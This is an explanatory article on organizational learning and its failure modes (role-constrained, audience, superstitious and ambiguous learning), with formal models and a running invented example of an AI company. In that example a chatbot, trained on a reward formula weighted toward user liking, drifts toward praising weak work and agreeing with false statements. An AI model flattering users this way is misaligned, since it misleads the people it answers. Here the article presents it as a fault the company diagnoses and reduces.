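# Incomplete Learning Cycles: How Organizations Draw Wrong or Unused Lessons from Ambiguous Experience

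## How an organization is supposed to learn from experience

Organizational learning, a field of management research and political science, studies how companies, public agencies, hospitals and armies change what they do after seeing the results of their past actions. Much of the field treats this as a loop in which people act on their beliefs about what works, the organization acts in turn, something happens in the world, and people revise their beliefs. *The Uncertainty of the Past*, a 1975 paper by the American organizational theorist James March and the Norwegian political scientist Johan Olsen, described this loop and pointed out that each of its links can fail. A loop with a broken or unreliable link is an incomplete learning cycle. In such a cycle, people may learn something true that never changes what the organization does, or the organization may confidently change course based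 on a lesson that its experience never supported. Companies that build AI systems face the same problem when they try to explain why one of their models misbehaved.

An organization has no mind to change, so the phrase "an organization learns" needs some care. Kim (1993), in *A Framework and Methodology for Linking Individual and Organizational Learning*, warned that a theory that ignores individual members ends up treating the organization as one large person. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, avoid this by saying that organizations learn by "encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior". A routine is a rule, procedure or habit that stores a past lesson, such as a bank's rule that two people must sign any transfer above a certain sum. A clerk who joined last month follows the rule without knowing which fraud prompted it. Routines are useful because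 they pass on lessons to people who never lived through the history, and because they outlast the people who wrote them.

### Cyert and March's firm

The loop comes from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, a 1963 book by the economist Richard Cyert and James March. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm—40 Years and Counting*, the introduction to a journal's special issue on the book, ranks it among the most influential management books of all time and traces current work on organizational learning back to its propositions.

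Cyert and March argued against the neoclassical model in which a firm works out the consequences of each alternative on a fixed list and picks the best. They belonged to the Carnegie School, a group of researchers who wanted a theory closer to managers' observed behavior. According to Augier (2009) in *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School*, the school held that decision makers often have several goals that they cannot measure on one scale. They have to search for alternatives, and how hard they search depends partly on the organization's slack, or spare resources. Much of the time, they use rules of thumb learned from experience or from other people instead of calculating.

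Such a firm acts in response to a comparison between a result and an aspiration level, the target that separates success from failure. An airline that wants 85 percent of its flights to leave on time treats 86 percent as a success and 84 percent as a failure. The two figures are nearly the same, but Levitt and March observe that organizations distinguish more sharply between success and failure than among degrees of either.

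The comparison has two effects. The first is trial-and-error learning, in which a routine becomes more likely to be used again if it goes with meeting the target and less likely if it goes with missing it. Levitt and March credit this rule to the 1963 book and add that the process behind it remains largely unspecified. The second effect is on search. *Exploration and exploitation* (March, 1991) gives the usual assumption that people search harder when the best option they know of is below the target and ease off when it is somewhat above. So an airline that would leave its boarding procedure alone at 86 percent starts asking how other airlines board their passengers when it is at 84 percent, below its target.

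In Kim's summary, Cyert and March also held that a firm responds to short-term feedback by fairly well-defined rules and adapts to longer-term feedback by more general ones. The airline might add ten minutes to its boarding time after a bad month, and after several bad years reconsider how it draws up timetables.

The target does not stay put either. Levitt and March report that researchers most often model it as some function of past results, such as a moving average. A simple version is:

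new target = (1 − w) × old target + w × latest result

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the target follows performance. Suppose w is one half and the airline aimed for 85 percent but managed 81. Its next target is 83, so a result of 84, which would have been a failure last year, now counts as a success. Organizations can also change how they measure performance, for instance by redefining "on time."

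This process works well in some settings. The cleanest evidence that Levitt and March cite comes from aircraft factories, where studies from the 1930s and the Second World War found that the labor cost of an airframe fell as the total number built rose. The curve has the form Cₙ = C₁ × n⁻ᵃ, where C₁ is the labor cost of the first airframe, Cₙ is that of the nth, and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, the hundredth airframe takes about a fifth less labor than the fiftieth. Later research found similar curves for many products, firms and countries, although the rate of learning varied a great deal. Most studies attributed more of the gain to accumulated production than to larger scale, newer technology or the passage of time. The conditions were favorable because the workers did nearly the same thing over and over, and the firm could count labor cost in hours or dollars. Few of the decisions that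 managers worry about are that repetitive or have results that are that easy to measure.

### What March and Olsen added

By the early 1970s the 1963 account could be read in two ways, which Schulz (2001) describes in a review excerpted in *Literature/1975/March*. In the first, learning is rational from the organization's point of view, because it aims at better performance and over time improves the fit between the organization and its surroundings. In the second, adaptation is slow, complicated and sensitive to small differences in how the organization works, so improvement is far from certain. March and Olsen favored the second reading. According to Schulz, they thought the rational adaptation in earlier learning models, including Cyert and March's, was probably unrealistic, because goals are often unclear or in conflict, experience can mislead, and people have trouble interpreting it.

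Their main change was to add individual people to the model. Kim describes the result as a cycle of four stages. Individual beliefs lead to individual action, individual action leads to organizational action, organizational action produces a response from the environment, and that response changes individual beliefs. "Environment" here means everything outside the organization that its actions might affect, such as customers, rivals, regulators or the weather over an airport. Because individual and organizational action are separate stages, a person can learn a lesson, even a correct and well-supported one, without the organization acting on it.

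Each link also rests on an assumption, and March and Olsen described one way each link can fail.

The step from belief to individual action rests on the assumption that people are allowed to act on what they believe. A nurse who has concluded that two drug labels are too easily confused needs the authority to change them, or at least a form for reporting them. If her job is to follow the existing procedure to the letter, she cannot act on her new belief.

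The step from individual to organizational action assumes that one person's actions change what the organization does, but how much they do depends a good deal on who the person is. The Systems Thinker's *Managing Organizational Learning Cycles*, a plain-language version of Kim's model, notes that a chief executive has influence because of the position, while hourly workers can have it through numbers if they are united. Most people in a large organization are in neither situation.

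Next, the organization's action has to affect the part of the world that people will examine afterwards. This condition is demanding because, as Levitt and March point out, an organization's surroundings consist largely of other organizations that are also adapting, so each firm's actions affect other firms' outcomes. The same routine may give different results in different years, and two different routines may give the same result.

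The loop closes only if people interpret the response correctly. They draw conclusions even though they usually have few observations and their judgment has the ordinary human weaknesses. Levitt and March list several of these weaknesses: people pay too little attention to sample size, attribute too much to deliberate action, and expect big effects to have big causes.

Kim also points out that if the environment's response never varies, people have no reason to change their beliefs or the actions that follow from them. An organization that isn't changing may therefore still have an intact learning cycle.

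### Two kinds of doubt about a result

The last link depends on two separate judgments, and people can be unsure of either.

Causal ambiguity is doubt about which action or condition produced an outcome. If a shop cuts its prices in the same week that its nearest rival closes, and sales rise, the owner cannot tell which event brought the customers in. More careful record-keeping may not help, because even perfect sales figures would be compatible with both explanations. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* notes that the links between actions and outcomes are often unclear when the environment is complex and much is changing at once.

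Outcome ambiguity is doubt about whether an outcome was a success or a failure. For example, a hospital might shorten its average stay from six days to four while more patients come back within the month. Its managers may agree on what caused these changes but disagree about whether the new discharge policy worked, because different groups in an organization often have different targets, or aspiration levels, and judge the same result differently. Levitt and March add that new leaders tend to judge past results less favorably than the leaders they replaced.

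The remedies also differ. The shop can reduce causal ambiguity with a controlled comparison, cutting prices in some branches but not others. An experiment would not help the hospital's managers until they decide what they want to achieve.

### Objections to the model

Later writers have criticized the 1975 cycle for what it leaves out. Kim objects that it contains no step by which the organization retains what a person has learned, so the lesson may be lost when that person leaves. He also objects that all learning in the cycle starts from the environment's response, so it cannot account for what people learn inside a firm independently of the outside world. He cites Roth's complaint that it neglects how people interpret events and share those interpretations. Crossan, Lane and White (1999), comparing several frameworks, noted that March and Olsen's has no group level between the individual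 and the organization.

The complaint about retention seems the most serious of these, but routines offer a fairly ready answer because they store what an organization has learned. The Systems Thinker adds an explicit stage for organizational memory to the loop. It also warns that stored procedures can become an obstacle when people follow them out of habit and stop looking for anything better. The missing group level matters for AI developers because teams do most of their work. The emphasis on the outside world matters too, since these companies learn a good deal from tests they run before any customer sees the product. Despite both gaps, the cycle can still serve as a list of places to look for a fault, though it does not fully describe how a company thinks.

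### The cycle in an AI company

An invented example shows the loop working as intended. A company offers a chatbot built on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The company first trained the model on an enormous amount of writing, which made it fluent and gave it a great deal of information but did little to make it a useful assistant. A second stage, called post-training, is meant to shape how the model behaves, including whether it answers the question, how polite it is, and what it refuses to do.

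One common way to do this is to use a reward signal, a number that scores each answer the model produces during training. The training process then adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In this company, 70 percent of the reward comes from expert graders' ratings of how helpful an answer is, and 30 percent comes from an estimate of how much users would like it. Both are rated on a scale of 0 to 10.

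The first stage of the cycle is a belief. An engineer at the company suspects that this formula makes the chatbot flatter people. She considers a user who presents a poor business plan. An answer that praises the plan gets 5 for helpfulness and 9 for being liked, and a candid answer gets 7 and 4. The flattering answer earns 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.2, and the candid one 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.1, so training will repeatedly push the model slightly towards praise.

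She is allowed to change the formula and does so, which is individual action. With weights of 90 and 10 percent, the flattering answer scores 5.4 and the candid one 6.7. She repeats the post-training with the new weights and runs an evaluation, a test set or simulated task that measures a model's abilities or conduct. Her evaluation has 500 messages in which a user shows the chatbot weak work or states something false. The old model responded with praise or agreement to 200 of them, and the new one to 75.

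The people responsible for releases look at these figures and approve the new model. The company then deploys it to the public in place of the old one. Her change has now become organizational action, and several million people are talking to a different chatbot.

The environment responds, and complaints about flattery fall from 12 per 100,000 conversations before the release to 5 in the following month, within the company's target of no more than 8. The engineer and her colleagues read the figure as confirmation, and a suspicion about the reward signal becomes something the team knows. She now has both the know-how (a setting that works) and the know-why (a reason it works) that Kim thinks effective learning requires.

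The lesson becomes a routine when the team writes the 90–10 weighting into its standard instructions for post-training. An engineer hired next year will use it without having read any of the complaints. The target also falls, from 8 complaints to 6.5 if it adjusts to results at the same rate as the airline's, and the company will look for another remedy only when the count rises above the new target.

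## Four points at which the learning cycle breaks

Every link held in the flattery example. The engineer could act on her suspicion, the company released the model she had changed, the release reduced complaints, and the team drew the right conclusion. March and Olsen named the failure of each link. The definitions of the four breaks come from two later summaries of their paper, by Kim and Schulz, which differ in places. Kim treats the breaks as weak or missing links, while Schulz treats all four as places where ambiguity enters the cycle.

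### Role-constrained learning

In role-constrained learning, a person's beliefs change but her job prevents her from acting on them. Schulz gives the example of rigid bureaucratic rules that keep people from changing their behavior, and he calls the result inertia.

Suppose the engineer's job is to run post-training with approved reward weights that only a committee can change. She reads a few hundred of the chatbot's answers and works out that the reward formula favors praise, but uses it anyway. The company releases another model trained at 70–30, and complaints stay at 12 per 100,000 conversations. Nobody changes the weights, although the rest of the cycle would work if someone did. The company could release a different model, users would respond to it, and she would interpret their response correctly.

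Because 12 is above the company's target of 8, its managers start looking for a remedy. Without her diagnosis, they may settle on something like a list of banned compliments. Meanwhile, she sees figures that fit her suspicion month after month, and is likely to become frustrated and then resigned.

The constraint can be unwritten. Kim takes an example from the organizational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, in which a leader steamrolls anyone who opposes his ideas. His staff accept this as the way he is, never point out when he does it, and end up making it easier for him. Kim also cites the economist Kenneth Boulding's suggestion that the basic unit of an organization is the role, not the person. If Boulding is right, every organization has some role-constrained learning.

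That can be useful, since the belief a role keeps someone from acting on may be false. A bank clerk may become convinced that the second signature on large transfers is a waste of time, and the bank is better off if he can't act on that. Levitt and March warn that an organization that changes often alters its situation before anyone has understood it, and is likely to drift at random instead of improving. Inertia does harm when the lesson it blocks is correct, but it also makes it harder to find out whether the lesson is correct.

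### Audience learning

In audience learning, the person does act on what she has learned, but the organization's action stays the same. The "audience" is the learner herself. Like a football fan who understands why her team keeps losing, she watches what the organization does and gets better at explaining the results.

Schulz describes a staff unit that develops powerful new solutions that the organization never implements because of cultural inertia. Kim defines the break more loosely, as a case in which the individual affects the organization's action "in an ambiguous way". His wording would also cover an engineer who sends a memo and then sees her company change something, but cannot tell whether the memo had any influence.

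In Schulz's version, the engineer at the chatbot company is free to change the weights in an experimental copy of the model. She trains it at 90–10, finds that flattering replies to her 500 test messages fall from 200 to 75, and sends the result to everyone concerned. The release group has a deadline and a checklist that does not include flattery, so it ships the 70–30 model, and complaints stay at 12.

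Now that she has a test result as well as a suspicion, the experience may be more galling. The company carries on as before, and nobody responsible for releases has used the document that contains the answer to its problem.

Such a lesson can still come back. Levitt and March describe "deviant memories", conflicting versions of the organization's history that subgroups keep alive. When the dominant group loses influence, these memories start to affect what the organization does. If a new head of releases asks why the chatbot flatters people, the engineer can answer right away, provided she still works there.

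### Superstitious learning

In superstitious learning, the organization changes its actions, but its people misjudge what the change achieved. In the 1975 scheme, the break lies between the organization's action and the environment's response. Kim says people act, observe a response, draw inferences and learn, but the connection they infer has no real basis. Schulz says the organization learns from an apparent response that it did not cause.

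Suppose the company releases the 90–10 model, but the engineer's 500 test messages are unlike what customers write. In ordinary conversation, the new model flatters people as often as the old one did. In the month before the release, a popular video had urged viewers to report flattering answers, and interest in it then fades. Complaints drop from 12 to 5, as they would have if the company had kept the old model.

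The engineer and her colleagues see the same evaluation result, release and drop in complaints as when the cycle worked, and they feel just as sure that they have learned something. Their confidence is therefore no evidence that the lesson is sound. They write the 90–10 weighting into the standard instructions, and if complaints rise again they will probably try 95–5.

The term's meaning has since changed. Schulz thinks it probably comes from another 1975 work, a book by Lave and March on mathematical models in the social sciences. By 1988 Levitt and March were using it for cases in which the experience of learning is compelling but people are wrong about how actions and outcomes are connected. This definition adds the requirement that the learning feel compelling. It also allows the action to have had a real effect, as long as people are wrong about what that effect was or how it came about.

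In one of Levitt and March's examples, companies promote managers who perform well, and those who reach the top become confident and overestimate how far they can control the risks their companies face. Their decisions usually do have some effect on those risks, so they are exaggerating a real connection, and the 1975 definition fits them badly. Levitt and March also describe conditions that encourage such errors, including very good times in which almost any routine succeeds.

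Maurizio Zollo, a management scholar who studied corporate acquisitions, later used the term for cases in which people's confidence exceeds their competence. His definition depends more on how good people think they have become at a task than on any single inference. Four variations on the chatbot example show how much the definitions differ.

| What happened at the chatbot company | 1975 sense | 1988 sense | Zollo's sense |
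|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints fell because interest in the video faded. The team is sure that the new weights did it. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complaints fell because interest in the video faded. The team credits the weights, but only tentatively. | Yes | No | Probably not |
| The release reduced complaints because it included better instructions to graders. The team is sure that the weights did it. | No | Yes | Yes, if the team now overrates its skill at setting weights |
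| The weights reduced complaints, and the team knows it. It now thinks it can cure any fault by adjusting weights. | No | No, as far as flattery goes | Yes |

Each sense of superstitious learning also requires different evidence. To show it in the 1975 sense, a researcher must find out what would have happened without the organization's action. The 1988 sense requires knowing the true connection between action and outcome and what people believe about it, and Zollo's requires separate measures of confidence and competence. The 1988 sense seems the most useful for a company that changes many things at once, because its actions nearly always have some effect and the usual risk is crediting the wrong action.

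### Learning under ambiguity

The last break is between the environment's response and people's beliefs. In Kim's summary, the individual affects the organization's action and the organization affects the environment, but the causal connections among these events are unclear. Schulz adds that people may not know what happened, let alone why, and that they piece together explanations from poor information and draw on myths, illusions or ideology. In a passage Kim quotes, March and Olsen wrote that a theory of this process would need "some ideas about the imputation of meaning and structure to events", meaning an account of how people decide what an event means.

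In this version of the chatbot example, the new release combines the 90–10 weights with new instructions for graders to mark down unearned praise. Flattering replies in the evaluation fall from 200 to 75. Complaints fall from 12 to 5 after the release, and this time the release caused the drop. The number of daily users falls by 4 percent.

The engineer credits the weights, and the head of grading credits her own instructions. A product manager thinks the chatbot has become cold and that some people who used to complain have left. The company's figures fit all three views.

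The company keeps the whole combination because it seems to work. Kim would say that the company has learned how to do something, but would doubt that it has learned why it works. This matters when the finance department asks to drop the new grading instructions, which take longer to follow, because nobody can say whether the flattery would return.

People in this position can be as confident as people with a superstitious belief, but they are more likely to meet colleagues who are equally confident of something else. Levitt and March report that leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on other people or on circumstances, while their opponents do the reverse. People who advocate a policy tend to think it failed because the organization did not pursue it vigorously enough. If complaints had gone up after the release, the engineer might have cited the increase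 as a reason to move to 95–5, and her critics might have cited it as a reason to return to 70–30.

The organization usually settles on some account and moves on. *Ambiguity in Organization Theory* (Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara, 2023) cites work by the organizational psychologist Karl Weick and his colleagues on what people do when several interpretations seem possible. People in that position look for an explanation plausible enough to restore their expectations and let their projects continue, and an inaccurate explanation can do both.

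A formal review may not settle the matter either. *Learning from the ambiguous past with project reviews* found that a completed project's past supported several interpretations. It concluded that such reviews are not effective for producing causal knowledge, scoring forms or checklists. They give people a chance to decide what the past should be about rather than identify what it was about. This pessimistic conclusion applies best to projects that nobody can run again. The chatbot company can at least train another model with the new weights and the old grading instructions.

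### When goals conflict

Retraining would not settle the disagreement between the product manager and the engineer, because it is about which goals the company should pursue. Levinthal and Rerup (2021), in *The Plural of Goal*, argue that such disagreements make interpretation critical to organizational learning. When an organization has several goals and the results conflict, somebody has to decide what the results mean overall.

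Early Carnegie research left room for interpretation only in deciding where success ended and failure began on a given measure. Levinthal and Rerup find a broader idea in March's later writing, where making decisions and learning from them also give people a chance to work out their roles, their values and who they are.

They discuss three ways people respond to conflicting results, without claiming that the list is complete. One is self-enhancement, where people choose the interpretation that makes them look good. The engineer's team could report the fall in complaints and dismiss the lost users as people who only came for compliments. Another is an open political contest over what the results mean. At the chatbot company, the engineer's team and the product managers might fight over which figure counts. People can also embrace the ambiguity, either to learn more or to enrich their understanding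 of what happened. The company might then keep both interpretations in play and ask some of the users who left what they had wanted from a chatbot.

However, keeping every goal in view can make it hard to improve. *Hoping for A to Z while rewarding only A* reports experiments on simple model organizations, in which a large number of weakly correlated performance measures led to a "performance freeze", where members could not find choices that improved results across all the goals. The problem grew worse as their actions became more interdependent. Concentrating on a few goals helped, as did assigning different goals to different parts of the organization or different periods. The chatbot company may likewise have to ignore some of its measures to change anything. It will then learn less about the goals it has set aside.

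Levinthal and Rerup's argument also makes it harder to say what an unbroken last link would look like. If people with several goals always have to interpret a response before they can learn from it, interpretation alone cannot be what breaks the link. A more workable test is whether they agreed, before seeing the result, on what would count as failure. If the company had decided in advance to accept losing up to 5 percent of daily users in exchange for fewer than 8 complaints, its managers would have had much less to argue about.

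### Telling the breaks apart

An investigator who arrives after the event can look for a different sign of each break.

Comparing what people privately believed with what they did can reveal role-constrained learning. The sign is that someone recorded a specific belief before the outcome but made no test, proposal or request based on it, and a rule or an expected penalty explains why. The record must predate the outcome because people who learn that a product failed easily convince themselves that they had seen it coming.

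In audience learning, the records show that someone tried to change what the organization did. The investigator finds the engineer's test and her message to the release group, but the release is the same as it would have been without them. The investigator should also check the minutes of the release meeting. If the group considered the finding and rejected it for a good reason, such as a serious new fault in the 90–10 model, the link between individual and organization was working.

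Superstitious learning in the 1975 sense leaves no such trail, so she needs a comparison group to detect it. The company could keep a random tenth of its users on the old model for a month after the release. If complaints fall from 12 to 5 in both groups, the release had no effect on them. If they fall to 5 only with the new model and stay at 12 with the old one, the release accounts for the whole drop. The result may well lie in between, with the link between action and response weak but not absent. If complaints fall to 8 with the old model and 5 with the new one, outside events explain 4 points of the 7-point drop and the release explains 3.

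For learning under ambiguity, she can give several teams the same records and ask each to explain independently what happened. Different answers suggest that the records do not settle the question. Agreement proves less, because all the teams may share the same myth. If the doubt is about causes, the company can train four models, one for each combination of old or new weights and old or new grading instructions.

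Superstitious learning and learning under ambiguity are especially hard for a team to tell apart, since in both cases it sees an action followed by an outcome. Their definitions also overlap, because superstitious learning in the 1975 sense depends on whether the action had an effect, while learning under ambiguity depends on what people can tell. The two usually occur together, since a team that could clearly see the effect of the video would not have credited the weights. The 1988 definition widens the overlap to include a team that credits the weights for an effect of the grading instructions.

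March's and Weick's later work distinguishes uncertainty from ambiguity. As Cappellaro and colleagues explain it, uncertainty comes from a lack of information, so more facts can partly resolve it. Ambiguity comes from unclear or competing meanings, so people need a way to interpret the facts they already have. By these definitions, the question about weights and grading instructions is mostly one of uncertainty, although March and Olsen's scheme puts it under ambiguity. The dispute over lost users is ambiguity in the later sense. March and Olsen's last break therefore includes both kinds of problem, and an experiment can settle the question about weights and grading instructions but not the dispute over lost users.

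Several breaks can also occur in the same episode, because people hold different positions. Suppose a support worker at the chatbot company notices that many complaints mention the video, but her job is only to sort them. An analyst notices the same thing and writes a memo that the release group ignores. The engineer's team never sees the memo and becomes certain that the new weights worked. The support worker's learning is role-constrained, the analyst's is audience learning, and the team's is superstitious. The breaks are connected, since the team might have dropped its false lesson if it had seen the memo.

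Repairing one link can also expose a fault in another. As long as the company keeps shipping the 70–30 model, nobody will discover that the engineer's test messages are unlike real conversations, so her lesson looks like a good one that the company is wasting. Once she has the authority to act on it, the company may adopt a change that doesn't help its customers and then credit it with the next fall in complaints.

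### Kim's three further breaks

An organization can also draw a correct lesson, use it and then lose it. Kim extends the 1975 cycle to show how an individual's learning passes into the organization, adding three more links that can break. He distinguishes what a person learns on one occasion from her mental model, a lasting picture of how things work that guides what she notices and does. He also includes the mental models that an organization's members share, which include its worldview and standard procedures.

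Situational learning occurs when a person solves a problem but does not carry the solution over to the next one. Kim's example is crisis management, and his counterexample is quality improvement, in which people systematically gather data, analyze it and standardize what works. At the chatbot company, an engineer might adjust a few settings to stop the chatbot from flattering users, then forget what she did. The sign of situational learning is that she has to solve the problem from scratch when it recurs.

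In fragmented learning, the person remembers the lesson, but it never reaches the organization's memory. Kim gives the example of universities, which may employ leading experts on management, finance and marketing but cannot apply that expertise to their own affairs. Very decentralized organizations run the same risk if their parts are poorly connected. If the flattery engineer keeps the reason for the 90–10 weighting in her own notebook and then resigns, her successor may go back to 70–30. Unlike in audience learning, the company may already have acted on the lesson, perhaps for years, while she was there to apply it.

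How much a company loses in this way depends on where its knowledge is. Kim imagines one organization that loses all its records overnight and another that loses all its people, and he argues that the first would be easier to rebuild. He says in support that companies that lose 40 to 50 percent of their staff each year struggle to accumulate what they learn, though he cites no study. Levitt and March put more weight on routines, which can survive considerable turnover, but they accept that organizations leave a good deal of experience unrecorded because recording it costs too much. A rule such as "use 90–10" is easy to write down and likely to survive, but the reasons for it and the cases in which it fails are more likely to leave with the engineer.

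Unlike the other breaks, opportunistic learning may be deliberate. A small group acts without regard to the organization's shared beliefs and procedures, often because those procedures would slow it down. Kim's examples are the separate team that IBM set up to develop its personal computer in record time and the Saturn car division that General Motors created. The IBM project seems an odd example of failed learning, since the company got what it wanted by ignoring its usual routines. But such a group may also ignore a routine that was there for a good reason. For example, a team at the chatbot company that has a month to build a version for schools might skip the standard post-training instructions and bring the flattery back.

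Such an exception may also leave the usual routine unchanged. Levitt and March note that organizations sometimes declare that an exception is not a precedent, which lets them be flexible now while keeping their routines stable for later. Opportunistic learning shows up as a departure from the written procedure, and if nobody revises or reaffirms the procedure afterwards, the organization has probably learned little from the exception.

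The Systems Thinker suggests remedies for all three breaks. People can turn specific insights into general maps of how a system behaves, and teams of managers can practice together on computer simulations. For companies whose culture hinders learning, it recommends scenario planning, in which managers work through several possible futures, and credits the method with Royal Dutch Shell's success in adapting to volatile conditions. It does not compare Shell with oil companies that planned in other ways, so readers cannot tell whether scenario planning caused that success or whether crediting it is itself a superstitious lesson.

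## What formal models show about false lessons

In a formal model, a researcher invents an organization, specifies exactly how it learns and what its actions actually achieve, and then uses algebra or simulation to work out what it will come to believe. She can rerun the model under different conditions, whereas nobody can rerun the oil industry to find out how Shell would have done without scenario planning. Because she decided what is true in the model, she can also recognize a false lesson. A model can therefore establish that a certain way of learning is enough to produce false lessons, even if nobody involved is careless or vain. Finding out how many real organizations learn that way takes data.

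### Routines that always succeed

Levitt and March trace much superstitious learning to situations in which an organization's judgment of its results hardly depends on what it did. One such situation is constant success. In a boom, when targets are low, or when people are so pleased with a decision that they see any outcome in a good light, only an exceptionally bad routine will seem to fail. The organization then credits whichever routine it happens to be using.

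A small model makes this exact. Suppose a hotel chain can train new staff with routine A, a week in a classroom, or routine B, a week beside an experienced colleague. Business is good, and the chain meets its target whichever it uses. For each new group of staff, it chooses A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Each success makes it more inclined to repeat what it just did, so p moves a fraction a of the way towards the routine used:

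after using A: new p = p + a(1 − p)

after using B: new p = p − ap

This is a numerical version of the trial-and-error learning of Cyert and March's firm. In this example, the chain starts with no preference, so p = 0.5, and a = 0.2. If it happens to use A for the first group of staff, p rises to 0.6. A second consecutive use raises p to 0.68, and a third raises it to 0.744. After two groups, there are four possible histories.

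| Routines used | Chance of this history | p afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| A, then B | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| B, then A | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| B, then B | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is 0.5, where the chain began. This holds for any p and any a:

expected new p = p[p + a(1 − p)] + (1 − p)[p − ap] = p

The terms containing a cancel out. On average, then, experience does not move the chain towards either routine.

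Any single chain does move, however. The quantity p(1 − p) measures how far a chain is from committing to one routine. It is 0.25 when p is one half and 0 when the chain is fully committed. Each round multiplies the expected value of this quantity by 1 − a², which is 0.96 here. After 100 rounds it averages about 0.004, so nearly every chain must have a p close to 0 or 1. Since the average of p is still 0.5, about half of all chains end up committed to A and half to B. In general, the probability of ending up committed to a routine equals the probability of choosing it at the start, so a chain that started at p = 0.7 would end up committed to A with probability 0.7.

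The managers of a committed chain have a long record of success with their routine and very little experience with the other. They may be sincere when they say experience taught them to prefer their own. Levitt and March describe this outcome in words, saying that early and fairly arbitrary actions determine which routines the organization commits to.

The result does not require the two routines to be equally good. Suppose guests give classroom-trained staff an average rating of 9 and the others 7, and the target is 6. Both routines meet the target, so half of the chains still settle on the worse one. Now let results vary, and suppose that a failure leaves p unchanged. The expected change in p each round is then

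a × p(1 − p) × (chance that A succeeds − chance that B succeeds)

A chain learns about merit only through the difference in the last bracket, which is zero whenever both routines always reach the target. It could learn which routine is better by raising the target to 8 or by comparing the ratings themselves, as a careful manager might. The model applies to organizations that record only whether they met the target, and its result does not show how common those organizations are.

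### Constant failure and moving targets

Constant failure misleads in a different way. In a deep recession, or with an impossible target, no routine succeeds. Levitt and March expect the organization to change routines often, in a fruitless search for one that works. The hotel model produces the same pattern if each failure moves p away from the routine just used. The expected new p is then p + a(1 − 2p), which moves the chain towards an even chance of using either routine. If a chain strongly favors A, with p = 0.9, its expected p after one more group of staff is 0.74. The chain keeps abandoning its current routine, and each time it has a recent failure to justify the change.

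Targets that follow past results can produce either kind of confusion, depending on the weight w that the organization gives to its latest result. If w is 1, the airline that tracks on-time departures sets each month's target equal to the previous month's result. As long as it keeps the same boarding procedure and its results vary only by chance, it will beat its target about half the time, whether the procedure is good or bad.

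If w is very small, the airline may keep succeeding or keep failing against its target for years. Suppose it averages 85 percent but inherited a target of 70, and w is 0.01 a month. After two years the target has risen only to about 73, so nearly everything the airline tried in that time will have counted as a success.

An organization that judges itself by its competitors can have the same problem. Levitt and March note that if every firm in an industry aims for the industry average, some are likely to stay above it and others below it. Firms above the average will find that whatever they do seems to work.

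They prefer a target that follows past performance, but not too closely. Such a target produces failures at a fairly steady rate however well the organization is doing, which keeps the organization searching for something better. Even random errors in measuring performance can help, because they make a successful organization experience some failures and try something new. They don't recommend a value for w, and there can hardly be a general one, since the right value depends on how noisy the results are and how quickly conditions change.

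### Rare failures

An organization that wants to prevent rare accidents has a version of the constant-success problem. Most months are free of accidents whatever it does.

Suppose a payments company has one serious outage a year on average, and that outages occur independently at a constant rate. After the latest one, it adopts a fix that does nothing. The chance of no outage in the next t years is e⁻ᵗ, which is 78 percent for three months (t = 0.25). If a hundred such companies each adopted a useless fix, about 78 would have no outage in the next quarter, which could look like evidence that the fix worked.

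The company would need about three clean years before a useless fix had only a 5 percent chance of producing a record that good. Even then, it would have less evidence than it might think. If the fix had halved the rate of outages, the chance of a clean record over t years would be e⁻ᵗᐟ². Dividing this by the chance under a useless fix gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the record favors a fix that halves outages over one that does nothing.

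| Time without an outage | Chance if the fix does nothing | Chance if it halved the rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 78% | 88% | 1.13 |
| 1 year | 37% | 61% | 1.65 |
| 3 years | 5% | 22% | 4.5 |
| 6 years | 0.2% | 5% | 20 |

An engineer who thought the two explanations equally likely before the clean quarter should afterwards put the chance that the fix worked at 53 percent. The clean quarter is such weak evidence that a manager who announces at the quarterly review that the fix has worked is relying almost entirely on what she already believed.

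Companies also tend to act after unusually bad periods, which makes the next period look better. If two outages happen by chance in one quarter, there is a 97 percent chance that the next quarter will have fewer, even without a fix.

Counting more frequent events would help. Suppose the company also has 40 minor outages a year, or ten a quarter, and counts only five in the quarter after the fix. That result favors "the fix halved the rate" over "it did nothing" by a ratio of about 4.6, which makes it slightly stronger evidence than three years without a serious outage. But it tells the company about serious outages only if they have the same causes as minor ones. Levitt and March discuss a related approach, in which an organization supplements its history with hypothetical accounts of accidents that might have occurred. These accounts are less affected by the disputes over blame and liability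 that often distort the lessons people draw from a real disaster, but they introduce errors of their own because they are hypothetical.

### Fast learners and false signals

How strongly should an organization react to its latest result? Park and Puranam (2020), in *Learning what they think vs. learning what they to*, use a common rule for updating a belief about how good an option is:

new belief = old belief + φ × (latest result − old belief)

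The learning rate φ lies between 0 and 1. A fast learner has a high φ, and her belief follows each result closely.

Suppose a company buys every month from two suppliers whose deliveries score 10 and 9 on average for quality, with a standard deviation of 2 from month to month, and updates its belief about each. If the scores follow a bell curve and φ is 0.5, the company will, in the long run, rank the worse supplier higher about 27 percent of the time. If φ is 0.1, it will do so only 6 percent of the time. The company makes more mistakes with the higher φ because it learns faster and so treats more of the random variation in deliveries as information about the suppliers.

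Slow learning delays a company's adjustment to real changes. If the better supplier suddenly declines, the company with φ = 0.5 closes half the gap between its belief and the truth in one month, while the company with φ = 0.1 takes nearly seven.

Organization theorists long favored slow learning. Levitt and March concluded that learning that is "somewhat slow and somewhat imprecise" often gives an advantage. They cited two models in support, one from Levinthal and March's *A model of adaptive organizational search* (1981) and one by Herriott, Levinthal and March (1985). In the 1985 model, competing firms divide their effort among several technologies. A firm's earnings from a technology depend on the technology's potential, how skilled the firm and its competitors have become at using it, and how much effort they all put into it. Firms tended to specialize, and the faster learners tended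 to specialize in inferior technologies.

This happens partly because practice improves whatever a firm is already doing. For example, a warehouse team might pack 100 orders an hour with its old software. A new program would let it pack 130 once the team had mastered it, but only 80 in the first week. The team may correctly see that the new program was slower that week, but wrongly conclude that it is worse and go back to the old one. Each further month with the old program then makes it harder to leave. Levitt and March call this a competency trap. They add that choosing quickly between routines makes the trap more likely, while getting better quickly at a new routine makes it less likely.

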